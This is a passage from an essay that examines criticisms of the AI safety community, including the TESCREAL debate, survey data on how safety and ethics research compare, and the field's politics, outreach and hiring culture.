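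Gebru and Torres also treat the movement's origins as a reason to distrust its priorities. According to TIME, they think its ideologies predispose followers to tolerate almost anything, including poverty and inequality, that makes a good future with AI slightly more likely.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, replies that the seven movements are not one ideology. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it causes deaths. They share assumptions, as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections, but nobody could predict their policies from those assumptions. Brennan also finds little evidence that members act on their wilder thought experiments, and points out that Torres, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about nearly everything else, also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

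### Does an idea's origin matter?

The usual reply to Gebru and Torres is that an idea can be true whatever its source. Bristow and colleagues report a version of this reply, that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people calling for it believe. The reply is correct but limited. Turing and Good saw the danger before any of the movements Torres blames had taken up AI, and Hinton's argument about digital learning doesn't depend on any view about eugenics. People can check such arguments without knowing who first made them.

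But Gebru and Torres are also arguing about what deserves attention, and even a true idea can get too much attention. Brennan thinks this dispute is factual too, because people will worry about AI if they believe it might kill everyone within 30 years and about other things if they don't, so the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it".

Whether the facts alone can settle the choice depends on the size of the risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose a sum of money could either save 20,000 people from a known harm or reduce the risk of extinction from AI by a thousandth of its current level. With about eight billion people alive, spending it on AI would save 400,000 of them in expectation if the risk is 5%, but only 80 if the risk is one in 100,000. In both cases the facts settle the choice for anyone who counts each living person equally. If the risk is 0.1%, the choice also depends on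 the philosophical question of whether to count future people. Spending on AI would then save 8,000 living people in expectation, so preventing the known harm is better for someone who counts only living people. Someone who also counts two future people for every living person would get 24,000 and choose AI.

The example also depends on a guess that the money would reduce the risk by a thousandth. Nobody can measure this, and the people most likely to estimate it work in AI safety and benefit from a high estimate. When outsiders can't check a number, they can reasonably ask who produced it and what those people would like to be true. They can ask the same about critics whose own field competes for the funding. The origin of a claim can be a good reason to look for independent estimates, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

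Values are harder to check than estimates. Bristow and colleagues associate alignment research with utilitarian values, which count everyone's interests equally, and AI ethics with giving priority to people who are already badly off. They suggest that background and privilege may partly explain the difference, but they offer no data. Even if they are right, explaining why people hold a value doesn't show whether they should hold it.

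### Harms that AI already does

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) has the best figures on what AI safety researchers neglect. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 11% of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the 4,226 ethics papers. About 1% of the safety papers included a study of people, compared with 10.5% of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

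Some of this gap follows from Silva and Oduro's definitions. They counted a paper on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treated the bias mainly as a problem of advanced AI safety, and they say they chose the narrow definition of safety that AI companies use. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a much broader definition that includes any project aimed at reducing harm from AI, but they find that people in the field often don't talk about safety this way. If ethics researchers study discrimination and safety researchers study loss of control, the gap may be a division of labour. It becomes a problem if governments and funders listen to only one side, as Silva and Oduro fear.

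Their results also don't suggest a field obsessed with catastrophe. Only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about scheming, controlling untrustworthy models, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Much of that work appears outside conferences, so the true share is probably higher. But most of the safety papers use automated tests to study models and pay little attention to people, whether the harm is discrimination or extinction. This seems to be a habit of machine learning, the field most of the conferences serve. Someone could check whether it comes from machine learning or from the safety community by comparing the safety papers with ethics papers from the same machine-learning conferences.

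The field's growth provides another rough test of whether the neglect of social harm came from the temperament of a small founding group. If it did, thousands of newcomers should have diluted it. The number of safety papers a year rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, but the share that mentioned harm to people barely changed, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25. This suggests that training and shared methods matter more than personality, although the first figure rests on only about 160 papers and newcomers may have learned the founders' habits.

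Some ethicists explain the community's focus on extinction by its demographics. Bristow and colleagues report the argument that AI will probably not hurt elites until it has hurt everyone else. On this view, well-off white men worry about extinction because it is the only AI harm that would reach them. But Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. If men in general also rank it last, being male can't explain why the community ranked it first. The same poll found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men. A field with more women might therefore well have chosen different problems, but the finding doesn't show which ones.

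### Politics and the public

The community neglected the general public, but it did pay attention to politics. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, sees its influence in a US Senate plan for AI policy, which had a section on safeguarding against AI risks. Jacob Metcalf, an editor of the First Monday issue, told Hendrix that groups linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress.

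The community kept away from the public partly on purpose, for reasons that may be mistaken. Transformer reports that many members thought publicity might start a race to build superintelligence. They had some reason to think so, because Bostrom's best-seller about the danger partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. The strategist Anton Leicht still argues that a popular movement could lose sight of extinction while trying to address everyone's worries about jobs, children and data centres.

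The decision also changed much faster than anyone's personality could have. After avoiding the public for years, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, have turned to public outreach. They met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026, and the next month Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco. Their temperament therefore can't have been the main obstacle, though it may still affect how well they do. The protest drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, with signs that few passers-by would have understood.

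Speaking to Transformer, Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, blamed the neglect of the public on the field's reluctance to do anything without "absolute concrete proof" that it will work. This would tie the neglect to the community's fondness for numbers, but the same community spent decades on a danger nobody could measure. Its members may have demanded more proof for unfamiliar work, like campaigning, than for work they enjoyed.

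Members of the field have made many of these criticisms themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, and their most common complaints were overly theoretical arguments and insularity. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect that something had gone wrong.

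### Discovering a problem and working on it

Some admirers of the early community think its make-up suits the field less well now. In the 1990s, working on AI risk meant developing an argument for years without evidence, pay or respect. Now researchers have to run careful experiments, manage large organisations and persuade governments. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces one mismatch to the culture of rationalists and effective altruists, who admire "wizard power", such as original research, more than the "king power" needed to recruit and lead many researchers.

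The history of other hazards gives this idea mixed support. Szilard needed an official to arrange the secrecy he had long wanted, but Rowland helped discover that CFCs threatened the ozone layer and also campaigned against them. The early community's members were not merely wizards either, since they started several institutions and found rich donors for them.

It is easier to show that some of the old traits have become less necessary than to show that they now do harm. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of AI safety people as of someone recruiting for a religion, but that the subject is now "super, super hot". Applications to one training programme have risen about twentyfold in three years. With so many people wanting to join, the field no longer depends on the few who don't mind looking strange.

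Close ties may do more harm now than they once did. In 2000 a small group of friends could help each other keep going, and they had no experiments to misread. Now that companies and governments use the results of safety tests, a shared mistake could affect many more people. Yet the independent researcher Alex Altair told Transformer that an applicant he already knows is much easier to take on than a stranger he has to vet. Each team has good reason to hire people it knows, but if every team does it, the field will admit newcomers more slowly than its growth would suggest.

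The founders can stay and keep looking for neglected problems while people with other training check the experiments, as Summerfield and colleagues have tried to do. To test whether outsiders are better at this checking, researchers could give the same set of anonymized safety papers to reviewers from inside and outside the community and see who finds more of the real errors.
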